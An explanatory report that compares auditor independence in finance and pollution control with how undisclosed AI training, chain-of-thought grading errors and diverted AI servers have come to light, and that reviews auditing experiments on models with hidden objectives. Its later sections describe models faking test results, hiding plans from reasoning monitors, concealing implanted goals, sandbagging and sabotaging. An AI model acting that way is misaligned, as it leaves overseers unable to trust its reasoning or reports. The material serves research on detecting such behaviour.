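In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email about the meeting, they thought the fees might one day reach $100 million a year. They kept Enron, and the next month they took Carl Bass, who had objected to its accounting, off Enron matters.

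A fee that is small for an audit firm can be very important to the people doing the work. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from giving up one client. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had built much of his career on the Enron account.

The amounts Enron paid gave Andersen a motive to be lenient, but they don't show that the money caused the failure. Some of Andersen's partners may have believed that the accounting was defensible. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, but those companies still pay for their own audits.

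Dyck and colleagues found that auditors often lose a client after exposing its fraud, which also suggests that payment matters. But a company whose fraud has just come to light may change auditors for other reasons. An experiment is a better test of whether auditors report more honestly when the company they audit does not choose or pay them.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes such an experiment, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its license, and no auditor could work for the same factory for more than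 three years in a row.

These safeguards did not work well. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but properly taking and analyzing the required samples would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

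- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

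Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, and 73% of the readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19% fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit. The auditors had made up many of their readings. If factories had been polluting just below the limit to save money, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too.

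Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat measurements were within the legal limits, compared with about 84% of the readings auditors reported. The new system reduced this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as auditors still placed 39% of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more violations under the new system than under the old one. This makes it unlikely that the experiment had attracted more honest auditors, or that extra income had made firms more careful in general.

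The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 factories and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that reduction would be about 43 milligrams per liter at factories that released their wastewater without further treatment, compared with a legal limit of 30.

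The worst polluters made most of the reductions, mainly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished factories. When it acted on a reading above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when it acted on a reading below 1.5 times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

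The estimate is sensitive to a few factories in the comparison group with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. But those factories had polluted heavily before, which suggests the high readings were genuine, so the larger figure is probably closer to the truth.

Roughly 30% of the factories in each group filed no audit report in a given year. The researchers suspect that especially dirty factories were less likely to file under the old system. If so, the worst pollution would have been missing from the regulator's files even if auditors had been more honest.

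### What the experiment can't separate

Auditors in the experiment became much more truthful under a system in which the factory neither chose nor paid them. This does not show that changing who pays would be enough, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. They had too few factories to test each change separately.

They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If auditors receive a higher fixed fee but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If a factory can still choose its auditor, it can look for a lenient one even if a central fund pays the auditor.

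The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group when the bonus started. This suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, but it is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

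Pollution is also easier to check than most corporate records, because a second team can measure it again a few days later. Nobody can repeat an AI developer's training from last year to see how many attempts the developer made.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to pay AI auditors without leaving payment to the developer. The money could come from insurers, from business customers in high-risk industries, or from a common fund distributed by a regulator. They recommend no particular option because there is so little evidence.

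Changing who pays AI auditors might not make them independent. Brundage and colleagues note that developers volunteer for outside evaluations and decide whether an evaluator sees their next model. An evaluator funded by a charity could therefore still hesitate to publish a damaging result. Gujarat's factories had to accept the auditor they were assigned, and that requirement is at least as important as who pays.

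### How often inspectors find poor audits

The PCAOB also inspects audits of public companies to see whether the auditors followed its standards. It inspects firms with 100 or more such clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Part I.A of its reports contains the most serious findings, in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it.

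These findings were common until recently. The PCAOB reported them in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024, across firms of all sizes. For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

The latest inspection results vary widely between firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives deficiency rates of 5% for Deloitte and EY, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The rates were much higher at the next two firms, Grant Thornton (33%) and BDO (34%). The PCAOB reports audits of brokerage firms separately, and inspectors found faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

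A bad inspection result means that the auditor could not properly support its opinion. It does not mean that the company's accounts were false. The PCAOB (2026) makes this point in its report on Deloitte, where it found Part I.A deficiencies in three of the 64 audits it reviewed. An audit without proper support is still more likely to miss both fraud and honest mistakes.

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, questions the latest improvement. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5% in two years. Kramer calculates that chance alone would produce a fall as large as the latest one about one time in 6,000. If the Big Four had continued to improve at their earlier pace, their combined rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%.

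Kramer suspects that the inspectors may have become more lenient. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. The PCAOB completed the four reports on dates up to nine weeks apart, after completing all of the previous year's on the same day. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before publication, so two of the Big Four might have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings.

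This evidence is circumstantial, and Kramer admits that it involves "piling one speculation on top of another." The calculation shows that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the result could reflect better audits, gentler inspections, or a change in which audits the inspectors chose. The firms had already been improving before the PCAOB's leadership changed. The law keeps the draft findings and the firms' objections confidential, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

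In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality presents the profession's view that firms have made meaningful progress on problems from earlier inspections, but it warns that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. That caution applies to good results too, since an auditor can follow every required step and still miss a well-forged document.

### What else changes under ISA 240

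The revised ISA 240 will first apply to the 2027 accounts of companies whose financial year matches the calendar year, which auditors will normally sign in 2028. The FRC (2026), the UK's audit regulator, published a British version in April. Audits of companies listed in the United States follow the PCAOB's separate standards.

The IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), a fact sheet on the revision, describes several other changes. Auditors may not design their tests to favor evidence that supports what managers have told them. Before finishing, they must reconsider whether they assessed the fraud risks correctly and gathered enough evidence. They must look into any fraud they find or suspect unless it is clearly trivial.

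Auditors must also learn how the company's whistleblower program works, if it has one, and how managers and the board deal with the allegations it receives. This could be one of the more useful changes, because employees are often the first to notice fraud. An auditor who asks how the company handled past complaints might hear about an accountant who objected to false entries. But the auditor will learn little if employees are afraid to use the program, or if managers have kept their complaints out of its records.

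Auditors of listed companies will have to describe in their published audit reports the fraud-related matters that needed the most attention. The board also considered making auditors state when there were no such matters, but dropped the idea partly because investors might take the statement as a stronger guarantee than an audit can give.

The revision does not change who chooses or pays the auditor. The board also decided not to require auditors to adopt a "suspicious mindset," because it wanted to keep audits clearly distinct from forensic investigations. No completed audit has yet had to follow the revised standard, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

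### The auditors' defense

Auditors argue that the public sees their failures but not their successes. Counts of exposed fraud do leave out the errors that auditors correct before publication and the frauds that managers don't attempt because they fear an audit.

In the Gujarat experiment, factories polluted less when auditors reported more honestly, which supports the claim that audits can deter wrongdoing. But factories under the old system were also audited, and most of those checked exceeded the smoke limit. An audit is unlikely to deter a company that expects the auditor to help hide the problem.

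Auditors also say that an ordinary audit is not designed or priced as a fraud investigation. They must form an opinion on a whole company's accounts, usually within a few months. They cannot search an office, seize a computer or force a former employee to answer questions. Fully investigating every company would be expensive and still might not uncover everything, as KPMG's six-month investigation of Wirecard showed.

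Many people expect auditors to find fraud. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects and what an audit promises the "expectation gap." For example, an investor may think a favorable opinion means the auditor searched for fraud and ruled it out, when the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance.

Some of the confusion about auditors' responsibility for fraud comes from the profession. When the IAASB consulted on the new standard, a few respondents wanted it to say that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud. The board refused, because auditors promise reasonable assurance that financial statements are free of material misstatements, including those caused by fraud. Auditors therefore have to look for such misstatements, though they can do the work properly and still miss one.

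The auditors' defense is strongest when managers and outsiders work together to produce convincing forgeries, and much weaker when the auditor skips an ordinary step. Andersen could have told WorldCom's audit committee that managers were refusing access to the ledger, and EY could have asked the Singapore bank to confirm Wirecard's balances. Neither step required an investigator's powers or a much larger fee.

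## How undisclosed training and diverted AI hardware have come to light

AI companies' undisclosed training has so far come to light mostly through labels left in software, the companies' own searches, and copyright lawsuits. Some companies deliberately hid the training, some left it out of their announcements, and some did not know about it. In the largest known case involving AI hardware, US prosecutors allege a fraud that used fake servers.

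### Cursor's unnamed base model

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. It presented the model as its own. It credited much of the improvement over the previous version to "continued pretraining," meaning further large-scale training of an existing model, but did not name that model.

By the next day a developer had noticed a model identifier that named Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined Composer 2. Both accounts could be true, since the employees may have run their own checks after the identifier became public.

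Cursor quickly confirmed it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of the pretraining came from Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor had done the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. In a response reproduced in Willison (2026), Kimi congratulated Cursor and said Cursor's use of the model was part of an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models.

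The identifier was weak evidence by itself because it could have been left over from an abandoned test. Cursor could also have renamed it in a few minutes, leaving the developer nothing to find. The confirmations from Cursor and Kimi settled the question.

This was an omission, and it is unclear whether anyone intended to mislead. "Continued pretraining" was accurate, and a careful reader could have asked which model Cursor had started from. The Decoder suspects that Cursor kept quiet because naming Kimi would have meant admitting that it could not build a leading model alone. That motive is plausible, but no public record shows how Cursor decided what to write. Fireworks presumably knew which model it was hosting, so at least one outside company could have corrected the impression from the start.

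### The disputed origins of Huawei's Pangu

At the end of June 2025, the Chinese technology company Huawei released the weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Within days, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis claiming that Huawei had built the model from Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from its competitor Alibaba. Huawei denied this and said it had developed and trained the model on its own Ascend chips.

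HonestAGI's main evidence was a "fingerprint" of the weights. The group measured how widely certain weights spread around their average in each layer of a model. This gave one number per layer, which together formed a curve from the first layer to the last. HonestAGI argued that later training changes individual weights but mostly preserves the shape of this curve. It calculated the correlation between different models' curves, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no such relationship. The correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B was 0.927.

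Even unrelated models can have similar curves. Suppose the weights in most models spread more widely in later layers. If this shared rise accounts for 90% of the variation in each curve and the rest is random, two models with no common history will have a correlation of about 0.9. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much higher 0.927 is than the usual correlation between unrelated models.

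Critics found that the difference might be small. A reply attributed to the Pangu team, posted in HonestAGI's online repository, applied the method to Baichuan2 13B, a model from another Chinese company. It reported that Baichuan2 had correlations of 0.84 with Pangu Pro MoE, 0.86 with Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.87 with a smaller, older Qwen model. Huawei stood to benefit from this result, but anyone could repeat the calculation because all the weights were public. If the figures are right, 0.927 is unusually high but far from conclusive.

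HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice in Pangu's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, and Huawei acknowledged using open-source code from other models. But the code only describes how to run a network, so a company can copy it and still train the weights from scratch. Open-source licenses also commonly require anyone who reuses code to keep the original notice.

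Soon afterward, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu accused colleagues of passing off other companies' models as Huawei's. The most detailed accusation was that a larger Pangu model, with about 135 billion weights, was a modified copy of Qwen 1.5 110B. Nobody has publicly confirmed who the writer was. The account also adds only limited support to HonestAGI's claims, because it mainly concerned other models and appeared after those claims had spread.

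The case remains unresolved, so it does not count as proven concealment. Early checkpoints could probably settle it by showing whether training started from random weights or from another developer's model. Huawei would have to supply those checkpoints, and outsiders would need some assurance that they were genuine.

### Anthropic's accidental training on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs that a model plans to cheat or cause harm. It is most useful when the model has nothing to gain by making its reasoning look good.

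Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a program or another model scores each attempt. Suppose a model writes "I can't fix this bug, so I'll fake the test result" and then does so. If the scorer is given only the finished work, that sentence doesn't affect the score. If the scorer is also given the reasoning, it may take off points, and the model could learn to fake the result without writing down the plan.

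The AI developer Anthropic disclosed such an error in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical fault had let scoring programs see the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, doing office work, and solving a small number of science and mathematics problems. The fault had also affected two models Anthropic had already released, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

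Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the models, but thought it might have affected their ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. Anthropic states in a footnote to the passage on the error that it removed some content to protect its intellectual property, so readers outside the company could not see everything it had written on the subject.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, criticizes the company's procedures. It also describes an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 that exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic reported that error when it released the model but had missed the larger one, so its account of how it trained Opus 4.6 was incomplete.

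Redwood argued that checking 100 random inputs to the scoring programs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning that should not be there, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). For an error affecting 0.01% of inputs, the chance is only about 1%. The person checking would also have to know that the reasoning did not belong there, and Redwood suspected that poor communication inside Anthropic was part of the problem.

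A more thorough check would be to change the reasoning in many episodes, leave everything else alone, and see whether the scores change. Redwood estimated that building a fairly reliable process would have taken one person about two weeks, but admitted that it was guessing about how Anthropic worked.

Anthropic later found that the problem had been more widespread. In August 2026 it published estimates, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, of how many episodes with exposed reasoning it had trained on.

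| Model | Estimated share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The 5.1% for Mythos Preview may not be a correction of the earlier 8%, because the two figures may measure different things. The 8% covered episodes that the fault affected, and the 5.1% covers those that Anthropic used to adjust the weights. Mowshowitz treats the newer figures as minimums. Anthropic acknowledged that it had several times believed it had removed nearly every source of exposure and then found more.

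The August report also disclosed a training attempt that Anthropic had abandoned. The company had prepared examples in which a model misbehaves and then admits it, intending to teach only the admission, but a bug caused the training to teach the misbehavior too. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the bad data, which produced Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As with the failed unlearning attempts in the invented virology example, the released weights would have contained no trace of the discarded training, so outsiders know about it only because Anthropic told them.

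Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic meant to hide the errors. But if an auditor had asked in early 2026 whether Opus 4.6's reasoning had affected its training, the company would have given a sincere but badly incomplete answer.

### OpenAI's search of its past runs

OpenAI found the same kind of mistake using a system it built to automatically detect when a scorer has access to a model's reasoning. It scanned earlier training runs, found several affected models, and published an investigation of the consequences. For one of those models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty scorer had graded 1.5% of the episodes in question.

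Outsiders had not noticed the problem. When Redwood criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently preventing this problem, partly because OpenAI's models seemed willing to write openly about misbehaving. Redwood's researchers study this subject, yet they could not tell from the models' behavior that the training had gone wrong.

OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning had probably done little harm. It gave Redwood Research an early draft of its investigation, discussed it in detail, and added information that Redwood asked for. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two main pieces of evidence for OpenAI's conclusion. Scorers that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as scorers that could not, and a measure of how well the models' reasoning reveals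 what they are doing stayed fairly steady during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and found no difference on this measure, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, but showed how these tests could have missed serious damage. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the scorer had lowered its score only in those episodes. Since 1.5% of all episodes were affected, this would have happened in about 15 of every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) OpenAI's comparison of scores could not detect an effect that small. But reinforcement learning can involve so many episodes that the model might still have learned to stop mentioning this wish.

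Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the training had hidden something of this kind. To make a better estimate, Redwood would have needed to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, but the company kept that secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI staff told Redwood that the imagined case was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

The reviewers judged OpenAI's argument without independently examining its training records, and Redwood had no right to demand more. The reviewers found the argument reasonable if OpenAI was being candid, but not at all convincing if they assumed the company had picked its evidence to reassure readers.

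### Training data revealed in copyright suits

Authors and publishers have sued many AI developers for training models on their work without permission. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including private messages. This process, called discovery, has revealed more about what developers meant to keep secret than any examination of their models has.

In a suit brought by authors against Meta, the owner of Facebook, court filings released in early 2025 showed employees discussing whether to download books from LibGen, a large online collection of pirated books and papers. One engineer wrote that downloading pirated files on a company laptop didn't feel right. According to an internal message, Meta's AI team had received approval to use LibGen for its Llama 3 model after the question went up to "MZ," whom the authors' lawyers took to be the chief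 executive, Mark Zuckerberg. One condition in the message was that Meta would not disclose its use of LibGen.

The lawyers calculated from other emails that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it told the public only that the training data came from "publicly available sources." The phrase was arguably true, since anyone with an internet connection can reach LibGen, but readers could not tell from it that the data included pirated books.

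This is the clearest deliberate concealment among the training cases, because the messages show people deciding what to leave out. It was not necessarily illegal, since Meta had no general duty at the time to list its sources. In June 2025 a judge also ruled in Meta's favor on whether it could train on the plaintiffs' books, but he stressed that the plaintiffs had argued their case poorly, and he left open a claim about how Meta had shared files while downloading them.

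OpenAI deleted some of its training data before authors sued it. In 2020 it had reported training GPT-3 partly on two collections called Books1 and Books2, without explaining where they came from. Court papers made public in 2024 showed that it stopped using them in late 2021 and deleted them in 2022, and that the two employees who created them had left. The authors suspect the collections came from LibGen.

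OpenAI first said that it had deleted the data because it was no longer using it. It later argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ruled that OpenAI could not give a reason for the deletion and also keep its reasons confidential. She ordered the company to give the authors' lawyers internal messages about the deletion, some from a chat channel whose name referred to removing LibGen. OpenAI said that it would appeal. The order did not require OpenAI to make the messages public. It also did not establish why OpenAI had deleted the files, and companies sometimes delete old data for ordinary reasons.

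In June 2025, in the suit against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that the company had downloaded nearly 200,000 pirated books in a collection called Books3, at least five million copies from LibGen, and at least two million from another pirate library. Anthropic kept them even after deciding not to train on them again. Alsup ruled that training on books could be lawful, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

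Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The company did not want people to know about this project either, according to an internal document that became public in early 2026. Alsup had already ruled that the scanning was lawful. Secrecy alone is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, since a company may want to avoid bad publicity or keep an idea from competitors.

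Messages like these provide evidence of intent, which weights and training logs lack. But they are a biased sample, because lawyers choose the most damaging lines to quote and much of the surrounding conversation stays sealed. Because the authors sued over copyright, they also had no reason to ask about, for example, a failed attempt to remove knowledge of virology.

### The Supermicro indictment

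Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, and the United States restricts sales of the best ones to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

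According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the customer and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they gave no specific value for the rest of the diversion.

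Supermicro's own compliance staff had doubts and, as the customer's purchases grew, held up shipments and ordered inspections, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly also arranged for a sympathetic auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the customer had enough data center space for the servers it was buying. Prosecutors also allege that a company auditor was elsewhere enjoying himself when he should have been at one inspection, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

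The real servers were already gone, so the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers. They staged some for a Supermicro inspection in August 2025, then reused them when a US Department of Commerce officer came to inspect servers in December. Before that visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then moved them onto the dummies and their boxes.

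The dummy servers were the physical equivalent of fabricated entries. An inspector who compared a list of serial numbers with the stickers in the warehouse would have found that they matched, just as KPMG found that Wirecard's transaction records matched its accounts. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would have been a much better test.

Prosecutors cite photographs of the dummy servers, encrypted messages among the people involved, and surveillance camera images that they say show Sun and the broker preparing the replicas to mislead inspectors. The Justice Department did not identify in its announcement who first raised the alarm, so how the case came to light is unknown.

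Earlier checks of Supermicro had not exposed the alleged scheme. In August 2024 the short seller Hindenburg Research accused the company of accounting problems, which the company denied. That October EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor mid-audit because it could no longer rely on what managers and the audit committee told it, as Gerut (2026) recounts in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*. In her account, neither warning concerned servers going to China.

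By then the board had already appointed a one-member special committee in response to an earlier letter from EY raising concerns. The committee reviewed 11 export transactions and in December 2024 said it had found no evidence that anyone at Supermicro had tried to evade the export rules. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, points out that the alleged smuggling was under way at the time. Eleven transactions are a small sample, and even if they included sales to the front company, the defendants had allegedly falsified the paperwork to show a genuine customer.

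The company is not a defendant. *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) describes it as a victim whose compliance team was deceived. After a second board investigation ended in August 2026, Supermicro (2026) reported no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left. The company said it had dismissed some employees for breaking its rules. It also reported no finding that it had directly sold controlled products to known restricted buyers. This is compatible with the scheme as prosecutors describe it, since the purpose was to sell through a company that looked legitimate.

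On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that servers were diverted, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or did.

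A simpler check may have stopped another attempt. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that smugglers ordered servers in October 2023 for a supposed customer in Thailand. The sale fell through after the company that made the chips for 600 of the servers tried to verify who would use them and could not. The charges do not establish that this was the only reason the sale failed.

These prosecutions concern hardware that could be used for undisclosed training. None of them shows what anyone did with the chips that reached China.

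These few cases are known only because something went wrong for the company or because it chose to disclose them, so they are not a representative sample of what AI companies do. They would not include a developer that renamed its files, kept its weights private and was never sued.

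## Experiments on finding hidden training

In experiments on hidden training, researchers train the models themselves, so they know what an investigator should find and can count the misses and false alarms. The results depend heavily on whether the investigator can examine only the model's answers or also its weights, an earlier checkpoint, or the developer's data and logs.

### Anthropic's auditing game

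In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective involved reward models, programs that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited flaws that it had read about but hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

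The teams did not know what the objective was or how the researchers had trained the model. Three of them could examine its weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, and did not find it.

Access to the training data helped because many kinds of training can produce the same odd answer. A team that found chocolate in a risotto recipe could search the data for "chocolate" and find a document explaining why the model put it there. The team without the data could notice the same oddity but couldn't trace its cause this way.

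However, the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show how much each contributed. The data also included documents that described the secret in unusually plain terms. A developer hiding a training run would presumably leave that run's data out of what it gave an auditor.

### With only the model's answers

Later experiments used AI agents as the investigators. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, they uncovered the same model's hidden goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with about 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained not to confess it. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses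 at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the target model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied passages for the target to continue.

Another tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation. One of the models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages, it often wrote as someone who worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had been full of such people. With this clue, the agent found the behavior in at least 14 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. Public chat products usually don't let outsiders make a model write the user's messages.

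Success also depended on how the researchers had implanted the behavior. Across all the tools, the agent's success rate averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behavior. It averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The model in the auditing game had learned partly from documents, so it may have been easier to investigate than a model trained another way.

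All 56 models were hiding something, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Two smaller tests included harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's usual audit caught three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators at the UK AI Security Institute examined five models that colleagues had designed to mislead them. At first, the investigators classified only one correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

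These investigators were looking for bad behavior, which is only an indirect sign of undisclosed training. If a developer secretly fine-tunes a model to write better code and the training works as intended, there may be no odd behavior to find.

Unlearning can leave signs in a model's answers, even to questions unrelated to the removed subject. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions before and after unlearning, then trained a small classifier to tell which version had produced each answer. It was over 90% accurate on unrelated questions, though not for every model when it had only the text of the answers.

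The researchers tested two unlearning techniques, NPO and RMU. NPO pushes the model away from its old answers about the unwanted subject and tends to make its other answers worse too. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the subject and changes less elsewhere. According to Paper Notes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, an unofficial summary of the study, the classifier detected NPO from text alone at least 99% of the time in a model with 7 billion weights. For RMU, its accuracy on unrelated questions was 96% in a model with 34 billion weights but only 54%, little better than guessing, in the smaller one.

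Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest model tested was only half the size of those in *AuditBench*. The classifier also learned from versions of a model before and after unlearning, and an outsider often has only the later version. Slides by Chen and colleagues report good results when a classifier trained on one model was applied to another, but according to the unofficial summary, a classifier trained on a Llama model transferred poorly.

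A classifier that is 90% accurate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have gone through unlearning, and the classifier is wrong about 10% of those models and 10% of the rest. It will correctly flag nine of the 10 and wrongly flag nine of the other 90.

A model's answers can also help show whether it descends from another model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model often still responds much like its parent. If two models continue the same sentences with the same words far more often than unrelated models do, one may descend from the other. *Stemma* (2026) also needs only the suspect model's answers, but it requires more detailed access to the possible parent. It assumes nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test.

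*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which the original developer trained on its data. Models tend to predict text they saw late in training better than text they saw early. If a suspect model shows this pattern for another company's randomly ordered data, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. The test needs either a lot of text from the suspect model or several newly trained models for comparison. The original developer also has to share at least part of its data order, which it may not want to do.

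### With the weights

Investigators with access to the weights can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Examining activations made the subtler unlearning technique much easier to detect. According to the unofficial summary, detection accuracy on unrelated questions was generally above 90%, even for models whose text showed little sign of unlearning.

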